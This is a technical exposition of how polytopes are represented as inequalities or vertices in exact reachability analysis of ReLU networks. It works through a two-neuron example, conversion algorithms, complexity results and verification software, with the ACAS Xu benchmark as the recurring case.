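# Halfspace and vertex representations of polytopes in exact reachability analysis of ReLU networks

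## ReLU layers, polytopes and the exact reachable set

Exact reachability analysis computes every output that a neural network can produce from a chosen set of inputs. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks proofs about how systems behave. Testing covers only a finite sample of a network's infinitely many possible inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that a network that does well on a large sample can still fail in new situations or under deliberate attack.

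The reachable set of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) can be computed exactly because the network is piecewise linear. A bounded, flat-sided set of inputs can be divided into finitely many polytopes (polygons, cubes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), and on each one the network applies a single affine formula, a matrix product plus a constant vector. The outputs therefore also form a finite collection of polytopes. A program can store a polytope as a list of the inequalities that bound it or as a list of its corners, and this choice determines which steps of the computation are fast.

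### One layer and its activation patterns

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. A ReLU layer takes a vector x, computes z = Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and replaces every negative entry of z by zero:

y = max(0, Wx + b),

with the maximum taken entry by entry. Each entry belongs to one neuron. The neuron is active at x if its entry of z is positive, and inactive if the maximum sets it to zero. The last layer of a network usually has no maximum and outputs z itself.

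An input's activation pattern has one bit per neuron, which shows whether that neuron is active. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, though many may never occur on a particular input set. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) index these patterns by vectors of zeros and ones in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*. Fixing the pattern removes the maximum from the layer's formula. The layer then computes y = D(Wx + b), which is affine in x, where D is the diagonal matrix with the pattern's bits on its diagonal. A whole network is also affine in x once every layer's pattern is fixed, as Gokavarapu (2025) shows in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* using one such matrix per layer. With two hidden layers and a linear output layer, the matrix multiplying x is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

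Conventions differ for an entry of z that is exactly zero. Xiang and colleagues count the neuron as inactive, *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) counts it as active, and *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives it a separate sign. The output is zero under every convention, so it is simplest to let both sides include the border. Each region is then a closed set, and neighbouring regions overlap along their shared boundary.

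The running example is a layer with two inputs and two neurons, with W = [[1,1],[1,−1]] and b = (0,−1). Written out,

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.

The inputs range over the square [−1,1]². At x = (1,1) the layer computes z = (2,−1) and outputs (2,0), so the pattern is (1,0). At x = (0.9,−0.5) both entries of z equal 0.4, so both neurons are active and the output is (0.4,0.4).

### Two ways to write a polytope

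A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Its H-representation (H for halfspace) is the system Ax ≤ b, in which each row describes one halfspace and the polytope is the intersection of these halfspaces. Here b holds one bound per row and is unrelated to a layer's bias. For the square [−1, 1]², the rows are x₁ ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1.

The V-representation (V for vertex) is a list of points v₁, …, vₖ whose convex hull is the polytope. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The square is the convex hull of (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1).

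By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities is the convex hull of finitely many points, and vice versa, so every polytope has both representations. Ziegler's lecture notes *Discrete Geometry I* (2013) prove this constructively. To convert points to inequalities, one writes down the linear conditions on x and the weights λ together, then eliminates the weights one at a time. To convert inequalities to points, one starts from a larger polyhedron whose generating points and directions are obvious and slices it by one hyperplane after another. Conversion is therefore always possible, though it can take a lot of computation. Fukuda (2004), in *What is the Minkowski-Weyl theorem for convex polyhedra?*, gives the version for unbounded polyhedra, which requires a list of directions as well as points. Reachability from a bounded input set needs only the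 points, because a ReLU network maps bounded sets to bounded sets.

Either list can contain redundant entries, which can be removed without changing the polytope. For example, adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 to the square's inequalities, or the point (0,0) to its corners, leaves the square unchanged. The shortest V-representation is unique and consists of the vertices. For a polytope of full dimension, the shortest H-representation is also unique, up to the order and scaling of the rows, and has one row for each facet (a face of one dimension less than the polytope, such as a side of a polygon). Flat polytopes, which ReLU layers produce very often, lack this uniqueness of the H-representation. For example, the segment from (0,0) to (2,0) in the plane needs the rows y₂ ≤ 0 and −y₂ ≤ 0 to hold it on the axis, but either y₁ ≤ 2 or y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 can set its right-hand end.

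### What a layer does to a polytope

In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) break a polytope's passage through a layer into an affine map, a division by hyperplanes and a projection.

The affine map x ↦ Wx + b preserves weighted averages, so it maps the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images. The image of a polytope is therefore a polytope. In the running example, the square's corners (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1) map to (2,−1), (0,1), (0,−3) and (−2,−1). The image is a diamond centred on (0,−1), defined by the inequalities z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3, z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3 and −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.

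The activation hyperplane of neuron i is the set where zᵢ = 0, and its two sides are the activation halfspaces zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≤ 0. Cutting a polytope along this hyperplane adds one inequality to the description of each part, so both parts are polytopes. For the diamond, the two activation hyperplanes are the coordinate axes. Because they cross at the origin, which lies inside the diamond, they divide it into four pieces, one for each activation pattern.

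The projection then multiplies each piece by the mask D, which sets its inactive coordinates to zero. This map is also linear, so each piece remains a polytope, though usually one of lower dimension.

| Pattern | Vertices of the piece of the diamond | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | the same triangle |
| (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (2,−1), (0,−3) | segment from (0,0) to (2,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,0), (−1,0), (0,1) | segment from (0,0) to (0,1) |
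| (0,0) | (0,0), (−1,0), (−2,−1), (0,−3) | the point (0,0) |

The triangle contains the vertical segment and the origin, so the layer's reachable set is the union of the triangle with vertices (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and the segment from (0,0) to (2,0), whose right half lies outside the triangle. Only a sixteenth of the square, by area, maps onto the full triangle; the rest maps onto the two segments and the origin. The reachable set is not convex, because it contains (0,1) and (2,0) but not their midpoint (1,0.5), so no single polytope can represent it exactly.

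The exact reachable set of a network f on an input set X is {f(x) : x in X}. For a deeper network, the three operations apply again to every polytope produced by the previous layer. Each operation turns a finite union of polytopes into another finite union, so by induction over the layers the exact reachable set is a finite union of polytopes. Each polytope in this union has its own activation pattern across all the network's neurons.

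The cuts of later layers can bend when viewed in the network's input space. The zero set of a second-layer neuron, for example, is a flat hyperplane within each piece made by the first layer, but it changes direction where it passes from one piece to the next. Gaines and Bi follow earlier work in calling it a bent hyperplane. In their illustration, three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions, and the zero set of one second-layer neuron forms a closed ring through six of them. Working piece by piece avoids the bends, because every cut is straight inside a single piece.

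### Linear programs, soundness and completeness

Most questions about a polytope in H-representation can be answered by solving linear programs (LPs), which minimise or maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. An LP solver returns the best value and a point that attains it, or reports that no point satisfies the inequalities. Two LPs give the range of a neuron over a polytope, a standard technique in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Over the diamond, z₂ runs from −3 at (0,−3) to 1 at (0,1). Zero lies inside this range, so the activation hyperplane of the second neuron cuts the diamond. If the minimum were zero or more, the neuron would be active throughout the diamond and the cut would be unnecessary.

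A verifier is a program that checks whether a network maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if this property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "violated".

Suppose that outputs of the example layer with y₁ ≥ 0.9 and y₂ ≥ 0.4 are unsafe. None of them is reachable, since y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 on the triangle and y₂ = 0 on the spike. A verifier that replaced the reachable set with its convex hull would still be sound, because if the hull contains no unsafe outputs, neither does the reachable set inside it. It would not be complete, because the hull contains the unsafe point (1, 0.5), and the verifier would report a violation that no input causes. A check against the exact reachable set is both sound and complete.

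Both assume exact arithmetic. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, states that its floating-point implementation does not guarantee soundness, despite safeguards against rounding error. Gokavarapu's remedy is to have the solver export a certificate that a separate program checks in rational numbers. For the triangle in the example, the certificate is the sum of y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, −y₁ ≤ −0.9 and −y₂ ≤ −0.4. This gives 0 ≤ −0.3, which is impossible, so the triangle contains no unsafe point.

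### The ACAS Xu benchmark and the case for the whole set

Much of the work on exact methods uses the ACAS Xu networks as a test case. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which can be replaced by an array of 45 networks that needs less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* describes one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

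Of the ten properties in the benchmark, the first four apply to most or all of the networks:

- Property 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.
- Property 2: in the same situation, that score is not the highest of the five.
- Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
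- Property 4: if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away at a lower speed, "clear of conflict" again does not have the lowest score.

Reluplex checks each property separately by searching for an input that violates it. Properties 1 and 2 place identical constraints on the inputs, so on the 36 networks to which both apply, a single exact reachable set is enough to check both, with one LP per property for each polytope in the union. Reluplex needed separate searches, which took about 110 hours in total for the 41 networks on which it settled property 1 (it timed out on the other four) and about 23 hours for property 2. Computing the exact set may still take longer, because it requires every polytope, whereas a search can stop at the first counterexample, and Reluplex found one for property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks. The exact set is more worth computing when there are many properties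 to check over one input set, or when some of them are not known yet.

The exact set can also be used to compute quantities, such as the largest value an output can take. Strong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where an engineer may want to know how far a small error in the camera image can turn the wheel. A yes-or-no verifier can only approximate this number by bisection, which takes a series of slow, overlapping queries. Given the exact set, one can maximise the quantity over each polytope and take the largest result. In the running example, the maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2, at the tip of the spike.

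Yang and colleagues stress that if the program also records which inputs produce each piece, it can trace a violation back to all of its causes. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats safety verification as a check on pairs of output sets and input regions. If the example layer must keep y₁ + y₂ at or below 1.5, only the spike breaks the limit. The spike comes from pattern (1,0), where the output is (x₁ + x₂, 0), so the inputs that cause the violation are those with x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. They form a small triangle in the corner of the square at (1,1).

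## How large each representation is and what conversion costs

A polygon has as many corners as sides, so the square and the diamond of the running example each take four rows or four points. In three or more dimensions, the two counts can differ. A cube has 6 faces and 8 corners, and an octahedron has 8 faces and 6 corners. The gap can grow exponentially with the dimension, so a conversion program can need exponential time just to write out the new list.

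### Boxes and cross-polytopes

The box [−1,1]ᵈ has 2d inequalities, an upper and a lower bound for each coordinate, and 2ᵈ vertices, one for each choice of signs. The cross-polytope, or L1 ball, is the set of points with |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1. It has 2d vertices, each with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, and 2ᵈ inequalities ±x₁ ± … ± x_d ≤ 1, one for each choice of signs. The diamond in the running example is a two-dimensional cross-polytope, doubled in size and centred on (0,−1).

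Boxes and L1 balls are both natural input sets. A box lets each input vary independently within a range, while an L1 ball limits the total change across all inputs. A box over the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network has 10 inequalities and 32 vertices, and either list is easy to store. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, a box has 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ vertices, far more than any computer could store. An L1 ball around the same image has 1,568 vertices and about 10²³⁶ inequalities.

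The number of inputs that vary matters more than the total number. If only 10 of the 784 pixels can change, the box is flat in the other 774 directions and has 1,024 vertices.

Some polytopes are small in both forms. A d-dimensional simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, has d + 1 inequalities and d + 1 vertices. Wetzlinger, Kotsev and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implementation of Polyhedral Operations in CORA 2024* that no bounded polytope of full dimension has fewer inequalities.

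### The upper bound theorem

Each vertex of a polytope in d dimensions is the only point at which some d of its inequalities hold with equality, a standard fact that *On Certain Polytopes Associated to Products of Algebraic Integer Conjugates* (2024) uses to find vertices. A polytope with m inequalities therefore has at most as many vertices as there are ways to choose d inequalities from m. Most of these choices give no vertex, and Peter McMullen's upper bound theorem of 1970 gives the exact maximum. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, it is

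C(m − ⌈d/2⌉, ⌊d/2⌋) + C(m − ⌊d/2⌋ − 1, ⌈d/2⌉ − 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. In five dimensions the formula simplifies to (m − 3)(m − 4). Twenty inequalities can give at most 17 × 16 = 272 vertices, although there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them.

A single piece of an ACAS Xu network's input space is defined by 10 inequalities for the input box and one for each of the 300 hidden neurons. The theorem therefore gives a maximum of 307 × 306 = 93,942 vertices for m = 310 inequalities. A program can store that many vertices, but an exact reachable set may contain many thousands of pieces. In d dimensions, the maximum grows roughly as m^⌊d/2⌋, which is m² for five dimensions and m¹⁰ for twenty.

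Dual cyclic polytopes reach the maximum number of vertices in every dimension, but other polytopes can have far fewer, so the theorem gives a safe upper limit but a poor estimate of the actual count. A polytope defined by 40 inequalities in 20 dimensions can have up to 40,060,020 vertices, while the 20-dimensional cube, also defined by 40 inequalities, has 1,048,576. Another polytope of the same dimension and number of inequalities, used by Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, has only 36,425. *G-ORACLE* (2026), which explores designs for energy systems, also reports vertex counts far below the worst case.

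### Inserting one inequality at a time

The simplest way to enumerate vertices is to solve for the meeting point of every choice of d inequalities and keep the points that satisfy all the others. For 310 inequalities in five dimensions, that means about 23 billion small linear systems. The double description method avoids most of this work. Motzkin and colleagues published it in 1953, and Fukuda and Prodon revisited it in 1996. It starts from a polytope with an obvious vertex list, such as a box, and inserts the remaining inequalities one by one. To insert a·x ≤ β, the program

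1. computes a·v for every vertex v in the list, which shows whether v satisfies the inequality strictly, lies on its boundary or violates it;
2. finds every edge that joins a strictly satisfying vertex to a violating one, and adds the point where this edge crosses the boundary a·x = β;
3. deletes the violating vertices.

In the running example, both neurons are active on the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. The method starts with the square's corners (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), where x₁ + x₂ is 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the first inequality removes (−1,−1). Both edges from that corner end on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the method adds no new vertex. At the three remaining corners, x₁ − x₂ is 0, 2 and −2, so the second inequality keeps only (1,−1). The edge from (1,−1) to (1,1) crosses the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 at (1,0), and the edge from (1,−1) to (−1,1) crosses it at (0.5,−0.5).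 This leaves the triangle with vertices (1,−1), (1,0) and (0.5,−0.5), which the layer maps to the triangle with vertices (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0).

The first insertion also shows why the program has to identify edges. The segment from (1,1) to (−1,−1) crosses the boundary at (0,0), but this segment is a diagonal of the square, and (0,0) is the midpoint of two corners already in the list. If the program added a point for every pair of vertices whose segment crosses the boundary, redundant points would accumulate at each step.

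Finding the edges takes the most time. A list of v vertices contains up to v²/4 pairs with one vertex on each side. When exactly d inequalities hold with equality at each vertex, two vertices share an edge if they have d − 1 of these inequalities in common. Otherwise the program needs a stricter test, either computing the rank of the shared inequalities or checking that no third vertex satisfies all of them with equality. The second test can require going through the whole list for every pair, so one insertion can take time proportional to v³.

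Here v is the length of the current list, which can be far longer than the final one. For example, adding the inequality x₁ + … + x₂₀ ≤ −19 to the cube [−1,1]²⁰ leaves a small simplex in one corner, with 21 vertices. A program that inserts the cube's inequalities first builds a list of 1,048,576 vertices and then discards nearly all of them. If it starts from the simplex formed by the new inequality and the 20 lower bounds, the upper bounds change nothing and the list never exceeds 21 vertices. Reachability programs usually start from the input box and add the neurons' inequalities afterwards, so the insertion order deserves some care. For random polytopes, *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) gives a milder average running time that grows with the square of the number of inequalities, though this figure leaves out the effect of dimension.

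### Reverse search and degenerate vertices

Reverse search, which Avis and Fukuda introduced in 1992, visits the vertices without keeping a list of them. It builds on the simplex method for linear programs, which moves along edges from vertex to vertex, improving the objective until it reaches the optimum. Because a fixed rule determines each step, the paths from all the vertices form a tree rooted at the optimum. Reverse search explores this tree from the root outwards.

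For example, on the cube [−1,1]³ with the objective of maximising x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the rule can be to raise the first coordinate that equals −1. From (−1,−1,1), the walk then goes to (1,−1,1) and on to the root (1,1,1). The search runs in the opposite direction, lowering one coordinate at a time. It accepts a step only if the rule would undo it, which requires every earlier coordinate to be 1. From the root it can reach (−1,1,1), (1,−1,1) and (1,1,−1). It can reach (−1,−1,1) from (1,−1,1) but not from (−1,1,1), because the rule leads from (−1,−1,1) to (1,−1,1). The search therefore reaches each of the eight vertices exactly once without storing the vertices it has visited.

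For a general polytope, the program keeps a table called a dictionary (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *An Efficient Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration of Arrangement*). Each inequality has a slack variable, which measures how far a point is from violating it. The dictionary writes m − d of the slacks as affine functions of the other d, and setting those d slacks to zero gives a vertex. A step along an edge, called a pivot, swaps one slack from each group. The d inequalities whose slacks are set to zero identify the dictionary and are called a basis in the rest of this section.

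A polytope is simple if exactly d inequalities hold with equality at each vertex. For simple polytopes, *Polyhedral Control Design* gives a running time proportional to m·d·v, where v is the number of vertices. For the largest possible piece of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 146 million elementary steps, up to a constant factor. The book-length survey gives a storage figure of v·d, which is the size of the vertex list. A program that writes out each vertex and then discards it needs working memory proportional only to m·d, the figure that Dong and colleagues give.

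Dong and colleagues study hyperplane arrangements, in which every meeting point of d hyperplanes counts as a vertex, even if some inequality excludes it. The 50 neurons in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network form an arrangement in the five-dimensional input space with up to 2,118,760 vertices. For an arrangement of m hyperplanes in general position with v vertices, a new pivot rule gives a time bound of m·d⁴·v, compared with m²·d·v for the Avis–Fukuda method. The new bound is smaller only when m exceeds d³, which is 125 in five dimensions, so it offers no advantage for 50 neurons.

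A vertex is degenerate if more than d inequalities hold with equality there. In the running example, this happens at (1,−1), where x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 all hold with equality. Any two of the three form a basis, so this vertex has three bases. The program lrslib, the standard implementation of reverse search, handles degeneracy by loosening the i-th inequality by εⁱ for a very small ε. Every vertex of the loosened polytope then has exactly one basis, but a degenerate vertex of the original polytope can split into several vertices. With the square's four inequalities listed first, (1,−1) splits into two, and the search visits both.

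The number of copies can be enormous. At each vertex of the 10-dimensional cross-polytope, 512 inequalities hold with equality, and the loosening can split the vertex into as many as 9! = 362,880. Allamigeon and colleagues timed lrslib on one processor core:

| Polytope | Dimension | Inequalities | Vertices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 55 s |
| Dual cyclic polytope | 16 | 32 | 980,628 | 225 s |
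| Cross-polytope | 8 | 256 | 16 | 11 s |
| Cross-polytope | 9 | 512 | 18 | 208 s |
| Cross-polytope | 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 4,287 s |

lrslib takes about an eightieth as long to convert the cube as to convert the last cross-polytope, although the cube has over fifty thousand times as many vertices. The double description method stores each degenerate vertex only once, but such vertices require the slower edge test.

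### Facet enumeration through polarity

Polarity makes converting vertices to inequalities the same problem as converting inequalities to vertices. If the origin lies strictly inside a polytope P, each inequality can be scaled to the form aᵢ·x ≤ 1, and the polar polytope P* is the convex hull of a₁, …, aₘ. Each facet of P gives a vertex of P*, and each vertex v of P gives a facet of P* with the inequality v·a ≤ 1. A program that enumerates vertices can therefore enumerate facets as well. The upper bound theorem likewise holds with the vertex and facet counts exchanged, so the convex hull of 310 points in five dimensions has at most 93,942 facets.

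For the diamond, moving the centre from (0,−1) to the origin and scaling the rows gives ±w₁/2 ± w₂/2 ≤ 1. The four coefficient vectors (±½, ±½) are the corners of a square defined by ±2a₁ ≤ 1 and ±2a₂ ≤ 1. The coefficient vectors of these inequalities, (±2,0) and (0,±2), are the vertices of the shifted diamond. Moving them back gives (2,−1), (−2,−1), (0,1) and (0,−3), as before.

Adding an inequality to P corresponds to adding a point to P*. *G-ORACLE* uses this to update its polytopes. It converts each new inequality into a point, updates the facets of the convex hull incrementally, and converts these facets back into vertices.

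Polarity requires a point strictly inside the polytope. A flat polytope, such as the segment from (0,0) to (2,0), has no such point, so a program must first find the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains it and do the conversion within that space.

### How hard vertex enumeration is in theory

Since a vertex list can be exponentially long, researchers measure the running time of vertex enumeration against the combined size of the input and output. An algorithm runs in polynomial total time if its running time is polynomial in that combined size. *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2008) proves that no such algorithm exists for general polyhedra, which may be unbounded, unless P = NP.

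Their proof starts from a directed graph with a weight on each arc. A circuit is negative if its weights sum to less than zero. Given a partial list of negative circuits, it is NP-complete to decide whether another one exists. To translate circuits into vertices, the proof first turns each arc from u to v with weight w into the inequality x_v − x_u ≤ w. Adding these inequalities around a circuit cancels all the variables and leaves 0 ≤ the circuit's total weight, which is a contradiction exactly when the circuit is negative. Negative circuits therefore correspond to the minimal contradictory sets of inequalities. Each contradictory set has non-negative multipliers that prove the contradiction, like the certificate for the safe triangle in the previous section. After scaling, all such multipliers form a polyhedron whose vertices correspond to the minimal contradictory sets. A fast way to list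 the vertices would therefore also list the negative circuits quickly.

This polyhedron is generally unbounded, so the proof does not cover polytopes. Khachiyan and colleagues prove a related result for polytopes, which is that listing all the vertices strictly on one side of a hyperplane is NP-hard when the polytope is given as inequalities. Finding one such vertex takes a single LP. A verifier that stores a piece as inequalities can therefore find one unsafe vertex quickly, but listing all of them may be much harder. If the verifier already has the complete vertex list, it only needs to check which side of the hyperplane each vertex is on.

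Efficient algorithms can list the vertices in several special cases, including simple polytopes, polytopes of any fixed dimension (such as the five inputs of ACAS Xu), and polytopes whose vertices have only zeros and ones as coordinates. *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2008) showed that the problem becomes hard again for unbounded polyhedra with such zero-one vertices. Even for the bounded ones, *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) proves that it is hard to estimate the number of vertices from the inequalities. A program therefore has no generally reliable way to predict how many vertices there will be before it starts listing them.

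The general bounded case still appears to be open. Khachiyan and colleagues left it open in 2008, and *On Certain Polytopes Associated to Products of Algebraic Integer Conjugates* described it as open in 2024. In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether every complete vertex list has a proof of completeness that can be checked in polynomial time. An algorithm with polynomial total time would provide such a check, so no such algorithm was known then.

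AI systems have since settled several related problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results as of 7 October, contains nothing on vertex enumeration. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes two OpenAI results from November that are closer to it. One shows that the shortest path along edges between two vertices of a polytope can be longer than any polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets. The other is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, which means that the number of arithmetic operations it needs does not depend on the size of the coefficients. Neither settles vertex enumeration. Long paths make the tree of a reverse search deeper, but the search's running time depends on the number of bases. Solving linear programs faster does not reduce the number of vertices that must be listed.

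### Conversion software

Most programs leave conversion to a few libraries. Cddlib implements the double description method, and lrslib implements reverse search. Both convert in either direction and can be called from languages such as Python and Julia. Mathematical systems such as SageMath also use them. The Multi-Parametric Toolbox, written in MATLAB and C, also converts in both directions, but its developers no longer maintain it.

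CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, has a polytope class that converts automatically when an operation needs the other form, as Wetzlinger and colleagues describe. To enumerate vertices, it passes the polar points to Quickhull, a convex hull algorithm. To intersect two polytopes given by vertices, it converts both to inequalities, combines the rows and converts the result back. To intersect a vertex list with a halfspace, it converts the list to inequalities, so a user who cuts a piece along an activation hyperplane can trigger a facet enumeration without noticing. To compute the exact convex hull of two polytopes given by inequalities, it converts both to vertices. Its union operation returns a convex enclosure, so an exact method has to store the polytopes of a union separately.

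Wetzlinger and colleagues timed both toolboxes on 50 random polytopes per dimension, each with between 2.5 and 3 times as many inequalities as dimensions. Average times in seconds were:

| Operation | Toolbox | 4 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex enumeration | CORA | 0.004 | 0.695 | 10 or more |
| Vertex enumeration | Multi-Parametric Toolbox | 0.007 | 0.793 | 10 or more |
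| Facet enumeration | CORA | 0.001 | 0.301 | 10 or more |
| Facet enumeration | Multi-Parametric Toolbox | 0.001 | 1.515 | 10 or more |

CORA took 0.005 seconds to maximise a linear function over a polytope in 50 dimensions, because an LP can use the inequalities directly. Converting a flat polytope also requires finding the flat space that contains it, which took CORA 0.112 seconds in four dimensions, 28 times as long as an average vertex enumeration. ReLU layers produce flat pieces so often that this step could take up most of the conversion time in low dimensions.

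Conversion errors can also invalidate a safety proof. A missing vertex can leave an unsafe output out of the computed set, while a missing inequality only enlarges the set and so can only cause false alarms. Quickhull programs normally use floating-point numbers, and rounding can cause these errors. Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding but is slower.

*Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) combines fast and exact conversion for 70,914 polytopes in four dimensions and 83,712 in five, a workload similar to an exact reachable set with many pieces. Qhull quickly computes a list of candidate vertices. An exact check then tests whether each candidate is a non-degenerate vertex and whether every edge from it leads to another point in the list. If the check passes, no vertex is missing, because a simplex walk along these edges can reach every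 vertex from any listed one. If it fails, for example at a degenerate vertex, cddlib repeats the conversion in rational arithmetic.

Allamigeon and colleagues check whether a vertex list is complete, even when some vertices are degenerate. Every linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex, so a list is complete exactly when the directions in which its points are optimal cover the whole space. Their checker tests this mostly by comparing sets of inequalities. It took 58% as long as lrslib's enumeration on the 20-dimensional cube and about 2% as long on the 10-dimensional cross-polytope. They verified most of its correctness proof in the Rocq proof assistant, but the central covering theorem has only a pen-and-paper proof.

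## Cutting a polytope along a neuron's activation hyperplane

An activation hyperplane divides a polytope only if the neuron's input takes both positive and negative values on the polytope. A program therefore first tests whether the hyperplane crosses the polytope and, if it does, computes the two parts. The test takes more computation than the split when the polytope is represented by inequalities, and less when it is represented by vertices.

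| Stored form | Does the hyperplane cross? | What are the two parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Up to two LPs | One extra row for each part |
| Vertices | One sign check per vertex | New vertices where edges cross the hyperplane |

### Testing for a crossing

On a single piece, the neuron's input is an affine function h. If the piece is stored as inequalities, finding the range of h takes two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. The method in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) leaves the piece unchanged if h is never negative, sets the neuron's coordinate to zero if h is never positive, and otherwise splits the piece. A piece that passes through all 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can need 600 LPs. A program that already has one point of the piece can skip half of them, because if h is positive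 at that point, for example, only the minimum remains to be computed.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) identifies LP time as one of two bottlenecks, alongside the number of splits, and uses cheap outer bounds to avoid many of the LPs. In terms of the network's input x, the function h has the form a·x + c on the piece. Over an input box with centre m and half-widths r₁, …, r_d, this expression ranges over

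a·m + c ± (|a₁|r₁ + … + |a_d|r_d).

The piece lies inside the box, so if this interval excludes zero, the hyperplane misses the piece. In the running example, a third neuron with input x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 would range from 1 to 7 over the square, so no piece of the square would need an LP for that neuron. If the interval contains zero, the program still has to solve the LPs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) also starts with estimated ranges for images and computes exact ranges only for the pixels where a split may occur.

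When the polytope is represented by its vertices, the test needs no optimisation, because an affine function on a polytope reaches its minimum and maximum at vertices. Yang and colleagues evaluate h at every vertex and sort the vertices into positive, negative and zero. The hyperplane crosses the polytope exactly when some vertices are positive and others are negative. On the diamond, z₁ is 2 at (2,−1), −2 at (−2,−1) and 0 at (0,1) and (0,−3), so the hyperplane z₁ = 0 crosses it. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) also read the neuron's exact bounds off the vertices, without solving LPs. The test takes one dot product per vertex, which is manageable for the box of ACAS Xu inputs but infeasible for an image in which every pixel can vary.

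If the neuron's pre-activation is zero at every vertex, the whole polytope lies in the hyperplane. This happens, for example, when all neurons in the previous layer are inactive on the polytope and the neuron has no bias. The neuron outputs zero whether it is treated as active or inactive, so the program can keep the polytope whole.

### Computing the two parts

To cut a polytope stored as a list of inequalities, a program copies the list and adds h ≥ 0 to one copy and h ≤ 0 to the other. The right half of the diamond then has five inequalities, although it is a triangle and needs only three. These redundant inequalities accumulate as the program processes more neurons. Gaines and Bi prove that the regions of a ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d facets on average over the whole input space, regardless of the network's width and depth. For five inputs that is 10 facets, while the program's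 list for an ACAS Xu piece can have 310 inequalities.

With vertices, a cut is one step of the double description method, except that the program keeps both sides. Zero vertices and the points where edges cross the hyperplane belong to both parts. Along an edge from u to v with h(u) > 0 > h(v), the neuron's input changes linearly and reaches zero at

p = u + t(v − u), where t = h(u) / (h(u) − h(v)).

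An edge with a zero endpoint needs no new point, because that endpoint is already in both lists.

The same t gives the input that produces p, since the network is affine on the piece. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses this to split pieces in the input space, taking h(u) and h(v) from the network's values and interpolating between the corresponding inputs.

### Deciding which vertices share an edge

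Interpolating between every positive and every negative vertex would also give the correct parts, but with many redundant points. Cutting a five-dimensional box in half across its first coordinate leaves 16 vertices on each side. These form 256 positive-negative pairs, of which only 16 are edges.

A polygon's edges need no separate update after a cut if its corners are stored in order. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur list the corners counter-clockwise, so consecutive corners share an edge. After a cut, the two new corners are adjacent in the lists of both resulting polygons, so the order still gives every edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur know of no equally compact representation for higher dimensions.

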